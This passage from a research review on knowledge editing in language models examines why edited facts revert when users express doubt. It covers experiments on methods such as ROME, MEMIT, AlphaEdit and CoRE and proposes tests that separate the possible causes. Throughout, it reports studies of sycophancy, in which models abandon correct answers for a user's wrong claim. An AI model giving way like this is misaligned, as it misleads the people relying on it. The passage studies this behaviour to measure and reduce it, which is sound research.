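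AlphaEdit's success was also easy to undo. Before editing the model, the researchers had it write passages supporting its original answer. When the edited model read these passages, the rate at which it chose the new answer fell from 79.4% to 5.9%, lower than the unedited model's rate. Irrelevant passages lowered the rate only to 69.4%, so what the passages said mattered much more than their presence. The drop to 5.9% could mean that the original fact was easy to revive, but it could also mean that editing had made the model follow any text more readily. Passages supporting a third answer lowered the rate to 53.6%, but that figure isn't a fair comparison because the third answer wasn't among the options the model could choose.

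The original answers also often came back when Gu and colleagues edited the same facts again, replacing the correct answers with false ones. The latest answer prevailed in 56.6% of cases with AlphaEdit, 8.4% with RLEdit and 8.0% with UltraEdit. A third round of edits aimed to restore the correct answers, but AlphaEdit's rate was only 56.8%, compared with 79.4% in the first round. Keeping a model up to date means editing some facts repeatedly, and an original answer may persist through more than one edit.

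### The model may defer

In experiments on unedited models, Shapira and colleagues found that trying to please the user explained little of the models' deference, although researchers often describe deference that way. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, then added a sentence in which the user, an acquaintance, a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool endorsed a plausible wrong option.

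All of these sources influenced the models' answers, and credible sources had much more influence than the user. The user had slightly more influence than an acquaintance. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's option.

In another test, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the reply or that only a private grader would. The user's claim had a similar effect in both cases. In separate checks, the models had shown that they understood who would read the reply, so they probably weren't ignoring the instruction.

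On this account, the model treats a challenge mainly as new information and gives it too much weight. A model that resists its users may also resist good evidence. In a comparison that included both right and wrong suggestions, Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from reliable sources, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%.

Shapira and colleagues also looked for shared mechanisms in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they collected 512 examples of it giving way to pressure. In half of them, the user questioned the correct answer without naming another, with messages such as "Option B just doesn't look right to me". They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that seemed to support this behaviour, and set them to zero. The models then gave way less often, even under kinds of pressure that hadn't been used to select the weights, and their scores on general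 tasks barely changed. But they also followed credible sources less often, even when the source was correcting a mistake.

When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as in the original selection. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. Giving way to users and learning from the conversation therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights.

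Nobody appears to have tried this on an edited model. A tester could set the same kind of weights to zero in an edited copy and then express bare doubt. If the pruned copy kept "Russian" more often than the unpruned one, the way the model handles new information would be part of the cause. That still wouldn't explain why the unpruned model answered "Persian".

Deference also predicts that the unedited model will abandon its own answers under the same challenge, and that the edited model will accept "Arabic" nearly as readily as "Persian". Deference would not explain well why an edited model rejects "Arabic" and defends its unedited facts but gives up "Russian" the first time the user asks "are you sure?".

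### Whether the earlier answer returns

If a model only went along with the user, its earlier answer might return once the pressure stops. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested this on unedited models. They used questions that a model answered correctly when asked in two different wordings. A user then pushed a false answer for up to four turns, by contradicting the model, asserting the false answer confidently, repeating it and appealing to authority. As soon as the model adopted the false answer, they saved the conversation and continued it from that point in several separate ways.

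Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer on 95.8% of the questions. When the researchers asked again in the same conversation, it gave the correct answer in 8.0% of these cases, compared with 89.0% in a fresh conversation. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model adopted the false answer on 92.5% of questions, but answered all of these correctly when asked again in the same conversation. A test that measured only how often the models adopted the false answer would show little difference between them.

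The wording of the question also differed between the same and fresh conversations, so the researchers ran a stricter comparison that kept the wording fixed. In 46 cases, Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly 16 times after the full conversation and 42 times after only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. In a related test, they removed the user's objections but kept the question and the model's correct first answer. The model was then right only 23 times, so removing the objections did not restore all the correct answers.

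Starting a fresh conversation didn't help every model. It made no statistically reliable difference for the Qwen and DeepSeek models. Six larger models run by outside providers gave 79 correct answers out of 87 in the same conversation and 75 in a fresh one.

For edited models, a fresh conversation needs a different interpretation. The user's challenge doesn't change any weights. If the tester asks the first question again in exactly the same words and the model always takes the most probable token, it must give the same first answer, "Russian". This would happen under every explanation. (With an in-context edit, the answer depends simply on whether the new fact is still in the prompt.)

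The tester can reword the question and ask it in a fresh conversation. If the model often answers "Persian" there, the edit was narrow and can fail without a doubting user. The tester can also ask again in neutral words later in the original conversation. A return to "Russian" would suggest that the user's doubt had changed the answer only temporarily. If "Persian" persists, the model may be drawing on a surviving memory of the original fact, or it may be repeating its last answer, as Llama 3.2 3B may have done with the false answers.

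### The edit may be a shortcut

An edit can make a model say "Russian" without making it treat "The dictionary is in Russian" as true. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares such edits to adversarial attacks, which change an image classifier's answer by adding noise that means nothing to a person. Editing methods also look for a small change that produces a chosen output. The researchers suspected that many edits link the subject's name directly to the new answer, so that the words in between have little effect.

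They tested this with negation. One edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. If the edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", it shouldn't also complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They also asked the model whether the new fact was true or false, and told it to rely only on its own knowledge. They tested nine methods, but not ROME. The table shows results for two of them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

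| Facts | Method | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" | Calls the new fact true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | MEMIT | 98.2% | 69.4% | 64.6% |
| | AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 73.1% | 76.5% |
| zsRE | MEMIT | 95.5% | 87.0% | 64.4% |
| | AlphaEdit | 94.2% | 87.5% | 70.9% |
| MQuAKE | MEMIT | 96.7% | 60.0% | 32.8% |
| | AlphaEdit | 91.4% | 53.4% | 33.5% |
| WikiCounterfact | MEMIT | 77.5% | 6.2% | 60.9% |
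| | AlphaEdit | 65.4% | 4.2% | 65.8% |

On three of the four datasets, the word "not" made little difference. The researchers also reversed the test by editing the model with negative statements, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". On CounterFact, after MEMIT edits of this kind, the model completed the positive sentence with the answer that the edit had negated (here, "English") 81.5% of the time.

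For the negated prompt, WikiCounterfact is a clear exception to Liu and colleagues' statement that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. With Llama, every method's rate fell to between 4% and 8%. The methods were less successful on these facts to begin with, but that doesn't explain a drop from 77.5% to 6.2%.

The negation results also lack a baseline from the unedited model, which might make the same mistake and complete "is not" with "French". In addition, Darrieux's mother tongue wasn't English, so a model that retained the fact that she spoke French could correctly write "is not English", and the test would count this as a sign of a shortcut. That probably explains only some of the replies, since an unedited model could name many other languages. Still, a counterfactual edit makes the negated prompt a poor way to tell a shortcut from a surviving fact. Corrective edits suit the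 test better, because "is not" followed by the new answer is then false.

The true-or-false question avoids this problem, and it suggests how doubt could undo an edit without the model deferring to the user. After "Are you sure?", the model has to check a sentence instead of completing one. On CounterFact, Llama edited with MEMIT called about a third of the new facts false, excluding those it had called true both before and after the edit. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was nearly two-thirds. In neither case had a user objected. If such a model says "Russian" and then has to check its answer, it may reject it for the same reason it called those facts false.

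A denial can have a similar effect. When a user insists that the answer "is something else", "Russian" no longer fits as the next word, even for a model that only continues text. The next most likely answer may well be "Persian", because the edit made "Russian" more likely without ruling out "Persian". Whether this counts as deference depends partly on the definition. Shapira and colleagues would probably call it updating on what the user said. The same process may explain why Ma and colleagues saw edits fail under doubt even in GPT-J. Repeating the dictionary's name during an argument could also weaken a ROME or MEMIT edit, because the key may change.

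If a strong shortcut makes the name and the relation bring out "Russian" whatever the surrounding words, a model that concedes the point and then repeats the full sentence should say "Russian" again: "You're right, I'm sorry. The language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary is Russian." A program that checks only for the new answer will miss the concession and record that the edit held. If the edited model passes the true-or-false and reworded questions but drops the new answer when a user doubts it, a shortcut is an unlikely cause.

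### Damage beyond the edited fact

Damage, unlike a shortcut, affects facts that nobody meant to change. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to each model, in batches of 100, so their results may reflect accumulated damage as well as shortcuts. The models might have handled "not" better after a single edit than after 2,000.

Gu and colleagues measured how far editing shifted the log-probability of the model's original answers to unrelated questions. The average shift was 6.32 for AlphaEdit, 4.71 for RLEdit and 2.46 for UltraEdit. AlphaEdit did best at making the model choose the new answer, but it also disturbed other answers most. Its scores on standard benchmarks also fell as the number of edits rose towards 20,000. A tester who picked AlphaEdit because its edits hold firmly could end up with a model that changes its answers more easily in general.

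Damage from the edit is unlikely to be the main cause of reversion if the model, when doubted, keeps its answers about unrelated facts as often as it did before the edit, and if it returns to the original answer in most cases where it abandons the edited one.

### Tests that separate the explanations

The table gives the result expected for the Dehkhoda edit under each explanation alone. It assumes the model answered "Persian" before the edit and "Russian" when first asked after it.

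| Test | Original fact survives | Model defers | Edit is a shortcut | Edit did damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare doubt | Most flips go to "Persian" | Flips about as often as the unedited model | May reject "Russian", then repeat it in a full sentence | Flips go to many answers |
| User names a third answer, "Arabic" | Rejects it, sometimes for "Persian" | Accepts it nearly as often as "Persian" | No clear prediction | Accepts it more often than the unedited model |
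| Reworded question in a fresh context after the flip | Mostly "Russian", some "Persian" | "Russian" | "Russian" only when the wording is close to the direct prompt | Answers vary |
| Negated question ("is not") | No clear prediction | Handles "not" as well as before the edit | Still "Russian" | Errors on other facts too |
| Unrelated facts, challenged before and after the edit | No change | Flip often both before and after | No change | Flip more often after |

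No single row is enough to show why a model reverts. Suppose, in an invented test, that the user expresses doubt without naming an answer. The model then returns to the original answer for 25% of the edited facts it knew, and gives the recorded answer for 4% of the edited facts it didn't know. Guessing accounts for about 4 points, which leaves 21 points as evidence that something of the original fact remains. Now suppose that the model accepts the original answer 70% of the time when the user names it, and a third answer 60% of the time, so the original's advantage is only 10 points. The same model can therefore revert mainly from memory when the user only expresses doubt, and mainly by following the user when the user names the original answer.

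Some patterns will remain ambiguous even with all five tests. Suppose both the edited and unedited models often change their answers under bare doubt, and the edited one usually changes to "Persian". The edited model may have abandoned the new answer out of deference to the user, then returned to the old one because the original fact was still stored in it. In that case, the tests can't assign a share of each reversion to either cause, because both were necessary.

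A return to "Persian" also doesn't prove that the original fact survived the edit, because the model could infer the language from other facts it has stored about the dictionary. Facts that are hard to infer from related ones, such as a person's exact date of birth, would make a better test.

The shortcut and surviving-fact explanations are especially hard to tell apart because an edit that changes only one way of producing an answer leaves the others intact. Both predict that the model will write the new answer but choose the original from a list. Removing the original from the list helps distinguish them, but a model that then chooses the new answer may only be picking the more familiar of the two remaining names.

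Damage close to the edited fact causes a similar difficulty. If unrelated facts hold but other facts about the dictionary start to flip, the edit may have disturbed all of the model's knowledge about the dictionary. Those facts could also flip because they conflict with the new answer, since an Iranian compiler and a Tehran publisher don't fit well with "Russian". Repeating the test with an edit that fits the model's other knowledge would help distinguish the two explanations.

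## Making an edited fact hold when it is doubted

### Taking the objection out of the question

Ma and colleagues tried several repairs on ROME, using 1,000 CounterFact facts. The repair that helped most under doubt changes the question the model has to answer and leaves the edit unchanged. It raised accuracy on the doubt prompts from 16.9% to 75.5%.

The edited model is first told to identify the knowledge requested in a text and write it as a subject and a relation, without the answer. For the Dehkhoda conversation, including the user's objection, the correct output is "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is". The model then answers with this sentence added to the prompt. The added sentence is the direct prompt, which uses the wording that ROME optimised and on which ROME almost never fails.

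In a variant, the unedited model GLM-4 does the extraction. Another repair changes the editing step. ROME normally computes its edit with short random texts before the direct prompt, and the researchers added longer passages and dialogues. The table shows how often the new answer appeared.

| Test | ROME alone | Edited model extracts the question | GLM-4 extracts the question | Varied contexts during editing |
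|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fill-in-the-blank question | 67.0% | 41.7% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| Related passage | 55.6% | 62.1% | 74.0% | 71.8% |
| Related passage, pronoun | 21.0% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 29.0% |
| Doubt | 16.9% | 75.5% | 51.3% | 13.5% |

When the edited model did the extraction, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions fell by 25.3 points. The researchers used GLM-4 instead because editing can weaken a model's reasoning, and this removed the loss. But the score under doubt was 24 points lower with GLM-4 than with the edited model, and the researchers don't explain why.

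The 75.5% probably overstates how well the method works. The extraction instructions contain three worked examples, all about the Dehkhoda Dictionary, and one of them repeats the test's denial word for word, followed by the correct extraction. For half of the doubt prompts, the model therefore only had to copy a pattern from its instructions. The leading challenge isn't among the examples. If 75.5% is an average over the two prompts, as the study's main figures seem to be, accuracy on each must have been at least 51%, so extraction also worked on many leading challenges. GLM-4's 51.3% doesn't support the same conclusion, because it could combine near-perfect accuracy on the denial with almost none on the leading challenge. For these repairs, the researchers report only accuracy, not how often the original answer came back.

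A more basic problem is that extraction drops the user's objection whether or not it is valid. If one user writes "that can't be right" and another quotes the dictionary's title page, both messages will probably produce the same direct prompt. Good evidence might still have some effect, because the user's words remain in the input when the model answers, but the method works by making the model rely less on those words. A company that puts such a step in front of its chatbot would protect its corrections, including any that have since become outdated.

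For in-context edits made with IKE, Ma and colleagues suggest detecting questions that express doubt, but they give no results. Detection would be worth trying, since IKE lost nearly all its edits under doubt.

### Editing with harder contexts

Adding varied contexts during editing raised accuracy by 16 points when the question followed a related passage, but lowered it slightly when the user doubted the answer. The contexts were related passages, unrelated passages and dialogues, and none of them disputed the answer. Adding objections is an obvious next step, though the model might then keep the edited answer even when an objection is correct.

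Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) present a more developed version of the same idea in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*. Their benchmark, CHED, places one distracting sentence before the direct prompt. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, the sentence may name basketball itself or something linked to it in Wikidata, such as FIBA, basketball's international federation. Rare, closely linked words distract the model most. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, sentences built on rare words linked to the original answer cut success from 90.9% to 72.7%, while common linked words cut it only to 88.0%.

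Their editing method, CoRE, changes how MEMIT computes the target vector for the new answer. Instead of random openings, it uses 15 sentences built around the subject, the original answer and the new answer. It also adds a penalty to the loss:

(λ/LD) Σ_ℓ Σ_{i<j} ‖h_i^ℓ − h_j^ℓ‖²

Here h_i^ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ when sentence i comes first, L is the number of layers, D is the length of each hidden state, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is large when the hidden states for the edited fact vary widely with the sentence that comes first. Park and colleagues found that an ordinary MEMIT edit increases these differences, and the penalty keeps them small.

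| Model | Method | No context | Context linked to the original answer | Context naming the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 90.9% | 72.7% | 46.4% |
| | CoRE | 92.4% | 83.1% | 55.4% |
| Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 86.5% | 71.0% | 50.5% |
| | CoRE | 88.3% | 79.8% | 63.0% |

An edit counts as successful here only if the new answer appears within 50 tokens and the original doesn't appear at all. This catches replies that start with the new answer and then return to the original, but it also fails some that mention the original without returning to it. One edited model wrote that Jalil Lespert's mother tongue is Dutch, the new answer, and added that he understands French. The reply counts as a failure because it mentions French, the original answer, even though the two statements are compatible.

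No CHED sentence questions the answer, and all of them come before the model has given one, so these results don't show that CoRE helps under doubt. The context most like a leading challenge is the one that names the original answer. In that context, CoRE scores 9 to 12.5 points higher than MEMIT but still loses more than a quarter of its edits. Ma and colleagues' experiment is a reason for caution, because their contexts also helped with passages but didn't help under doubt. Unlike their method, CoRE adds the penalty and uses sentences that contain the original answer.

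Park and colleagues' comparison of speakers is more relevant to a challenge. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct sentences linked to the original answer, either as plain text or as a message from the user. Moving the sentences to the user's turn lowered MEMIT's success from 86.5% to 73.9% and CoRE's from 93.8% to 84.9%. These scores check only the first 10 tokens, so they are higher than those in the table. Part of the drop comes from the chat format, since random sentences in the user's turn also lowered success, by 5.0 points for MEMIT and 3.2 for CoRE. The remaining 7.6 and 5.7 points come from presenting related sentences as the user's, even though the user has not objected to anything. The researchers suspect that training on user preferences makes models attend too much to what users write.

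A high CHED score may not mean that an edit will hold when a user doubts it either. AlphaEdit averages 91.0% on the benchmark in *SUIT* (2025), close to the 93.7% for SUIT, a later editing method, but it did poorly when Slocum and colleagues challenged its edits on Llama 3.3 70B. SUIT's scores shouldn't be compared with CoRE's. With the original answer in the context, MEMIT scores 73.6% in one paper and 46.4% in the other, so the test conditions must differ.

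### Practising the new answer in full replies

*EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Most editing methods train the model to predict the new answer after text it did not write. In use, the model continues its own text, and a few sentences of its own reasoning can make it return to the original fact. When a user doubts its answer, the model often writes this kind of reasoning before answering again.

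EtCon edits in two stages. First, the unedited model writes out its reasoning for a question, and the researchers replace its final answer with the new one, discarding chains of reasoning that clash with it. They then train selected feed-forward layers on the result. For each token, let r be its probability under the current weights divided by its probability before the edit. The loss is

−E[min(r, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε))]

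where clip holds r within the stated limits. Once r exceeds 1 + ε, the loss stops changing and the token no longer pushes the weights, so no single edit can move them far.

The second stage, which the researchers call consolidation, uses reinforcement learning. The edited model writes several complete replies to the same question, and each gets a reward for reaching the new answer, following the required format, avoiding stray text and reasoning consistently. Training then favours replies that scored above the group's average. A reply whose reasoning returns to the original answer gets a lower reward than one that stays with the new answer.

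To see what consolidation adds, Li and colleagues applied it after other editing methods. They made 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one after another, and judged the model's freely written replies. Consolidation raised the share of successful edits from 16.6% to 62.9% for FT-M and from 18.7% to 50.4% for AlphaEdit. Without a prior edit, it raised the share only from 2.8% to 5.2%, and Li and colleagues conclude that the fact must already be in the weights. A simpler explanation is that if none of the model's replies contains the new answer, none earns the accuracy reward, so comparing replies within the group can't teach the model to prefer that answer.

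These scores come from questions without a user's challenge, so they don't measure whether the edits hold when a user doubts them. On CounterFact, the full EtCon method succeeded on 59.6% of edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 3.2% for FT-M. Even with EtCon, about 400 of the 1,000 facts would be excluded from a test of user challenges because their edits had already failed.

Researchers could extend consolidation to doubt by having the model write its replies after "are you sure?" and rewarding those that keep the new answer. This would work only if the model kept the new answer at least occasionally. In the 2026 retest by Cao and colleagues, only 3% of ROME's edits to Llama2-7B survived the denial. If each reply had a 3% chance of keeping the new answer, a group of eight would contain at least one such reply only 22% of the time. Starting with milder challenges, or with edits that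 already hold fairly well, would produce more replies to reward.

### Training the model to stand its ground

Other researchers try to make the whole model less deferential instead of working on individual facts. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy under Pressure*, propose a method called Pressure-Tune and test it on unedited models. They built 11,190 short dialogues from the ARC-Challenge training questions. In each, the model answers a science question correctly, and the user says it is wrong and names an incorrect option. The model learns to explain why the user's option is wrong, defend the correct one and repeat it. A stronger model, given the correct answer, wrote the training replies.

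The test uses the same kind of leading challenge on new ARC questions. Whether the model's first answer was right or wrong, the user names a wrong option that the model didn't choose. The resistance rate is the share of all conversations in which the model doesn't adopt the user's option.

| Model | Right answers changed to the user's wrong one | Resistance rate | Accuracy without pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
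| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.3% → 41.7% | 1.5% → 54.6% | 89.8% → 89.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.1% → 31.8% | 0.7% → 60.3% | 79.3% → 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.1% → 12.0% | 6.4% → 82.9% | 80.3% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 93.2% → 62.0% | 5.8% → 33.8% | 76.0% → 76.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.1% → 1.0% | 48.3% → 95.7% | 85.2% → 85.2% |

These are large gains, mostly with little loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also tested two rival methods, PinSFT and PinSPT. On Qwen2.5-7B, PinSFT reached a higher resistance rate (81.1%), but accuracy without pressure dropped to 67.8%. PinSPT kept accuracy at 89.2% but left the resistance rate at 0.1%.

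However, the user is wrong in every training dialogue and every test conversation, so a model that ignored users would have a resistance rate of 100%. Zhang and colleagues say that the method preserves responsiveness to valid feedback, but they report no test in which the user is right. The score also counts a switch to an answer that is neither the edited fact nor the user's answer as resistance, so it can hide cases where the model abandons the edited fact. The training also doesn't include users who express doubt without naming an answer.

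Whether Pressure-Tune would protect an edit depends on what the model learns from the dialogues. It may learn to keep its earlier answer, in which case an edited model that has answered "Russian" should stay with "Russian". But it may instead learn to reason from its stored knowledge and reject anything that conflicts with it. For the Dehkhoda edit, most of that knowledge supports "Persian", so the training would then strengthen the original answer. The dialogues are consistent with both possibilities, because the model's earlier answer is always correct and usually the one its pretraining supports.

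The replies that Zhang and colleagues collected may already contain some evidence. When Qwen3-4B began with a wrong answer and the user named another wrong one, the model adopted the user's option in 156 of 174 cases before the training and 40 of 173 after it. The results don't separate the other replies into those that kept the first wrong answer and those that found the right one. If most kept it, the model has learned to defend its earlier answer, which should help edited facts hold. If many found the right one, the training may have strengthened the model's reliance on what it already knew.

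A direct test needs to put the same bare doubt to four versions of one model: the original, one with only the edit, one with only Pressure-Tune, and one with both. If Pressure-Tune is applied after the edit, the fine-tuning could weaken the edit, so the tester should check that the model still gives the new answer before challenging it.

### When the model ought to give way

All these repairs are meant to make the new answer survive, which isn't always the right result. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, treat editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. They point out that tests of editing don't distinguish when a model should accept an update from when it should refuse one. Developers want a model to accept their edits, however surprising. But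 some users of a public chatbot will ask it to believe false things, and it may do better to doubt what they say.

Hase and colleagues take Bayesian reasoning as their standard. Applied to a challenge, it says

odds after = odds before × P(message | answer right) / P(message | answer wrong)

where the odds are those that the model's answer is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users write "are you sure?" after 20% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model that is 95% confident has odds of 19 to 1. The question multiplies them by 20/30, giving 12.7 to 1, or 93%. The model should keep its answer and perhaps say that it is a little less certain.

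Now suppose the user quotes a relevant passage from a reliable source that contradicts the answer, and that this happens after 0.5% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The odds that the answer is right fall by a factor of 60, to about 0.3 to 1. The model's confidence drops to 24%, so it should change its answer.

By the same arithmetic, if a weak edit leaves the model only 60% confident in "Russian", the mild doubt in the first example lowers that to 50%. Such a model needs a stronger edit, because training it to resist pressure would only hide the weakness.

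It is less clear what should make a model confident in an edited fact. A person told that the Space Needle is in London, an example from Hase and colleagues, will want to know who says so. An edit usually consists of a prompt and an answer, with no source or supporting evidence. The model has no record that a developer checked the fact, while the user's objection is in the conversation. Synthetic document finetuning surrounds the new fact with apparent sources, which may partly explain why the fact holds up better.

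Hase and colleagues also note that a model can express confidence in two ways, through the probability it gives an answer and through what it says about its own certainty. Editing may change the probability without changing the stated certainty. ROME's objective, for example, covers only the probability, whereas a user who asks "are you sure?" is asking about the stated certainty. A tester could ask edited and unedited models how certain they are, without challenging their answers, and see whether the stated certainty matches the probability.

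It is uncertain how well current models can tell good evidence from bad. Hase and colleagues cite work in which models learned more during fine-tuning from sources that had proved informative, and other work in which models used poor signals to judge whether retrieved documents were trustworthy. Any repair that makes a model stubborn could damage whatever ability it has to judge evidence. Shapira and colleagues saw this side effect when they disabled weights linked to deference.

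A test of a repair should therefore report two rates together: K, the share of edited answers that the model keeps after bare doubt, and A, the share of well-supported corrections that it accepts. The model gives way to bare doubt at a rate of 1 − K, so

D = A − (1 − K)

measures how much more readily it yields to evidence than to doubt alone. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Keeps its answer after bare doubt (K) | Accepts a well-supported correction (A) | Difference (D) |
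|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all objections | 96% | 6% | 2 points |
| Defers to most objections | 40% | 94% | 34 points |
| Weighs the evidence | 88% | 82% | 70 points |

If models were ranked by K alone, the model that ignores every objection would rank first. D makes this problem visible, but it shouldn't replace the two rates, because very different models can have the same D.

Counterfactual edits make A easy to measure, because real sources contradict the new answer. The model should keep "Russian" when the user only asks "are you sure?", and switch to "Persian" when the user adds a quotation from the dictionary's publisher. Both messages should open with the same words, and the one without evidence should include an irrelevant passage about as long as the quotation, so that only the evidence differs.

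A test of corrective edits needs both sources the model should reject and sources it should accept. For example, a genuine but old news article naming Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist should not make the model abandon a later correction. To test whether the model abandons an edit when it should, the tester can edit in an outdated name and then supply a dated announcement of the successor.

The evidence should also be specific enough for the model to evaluate, such as a quoted passage with a date and a named publisher. A user who says only that "reliable sources" disagree offers little more than a denial. Users can also make up sources, as the invented citations in SycEval illustrate. The test should include conversations with fabricated support as a separate group and exclude their results from A.
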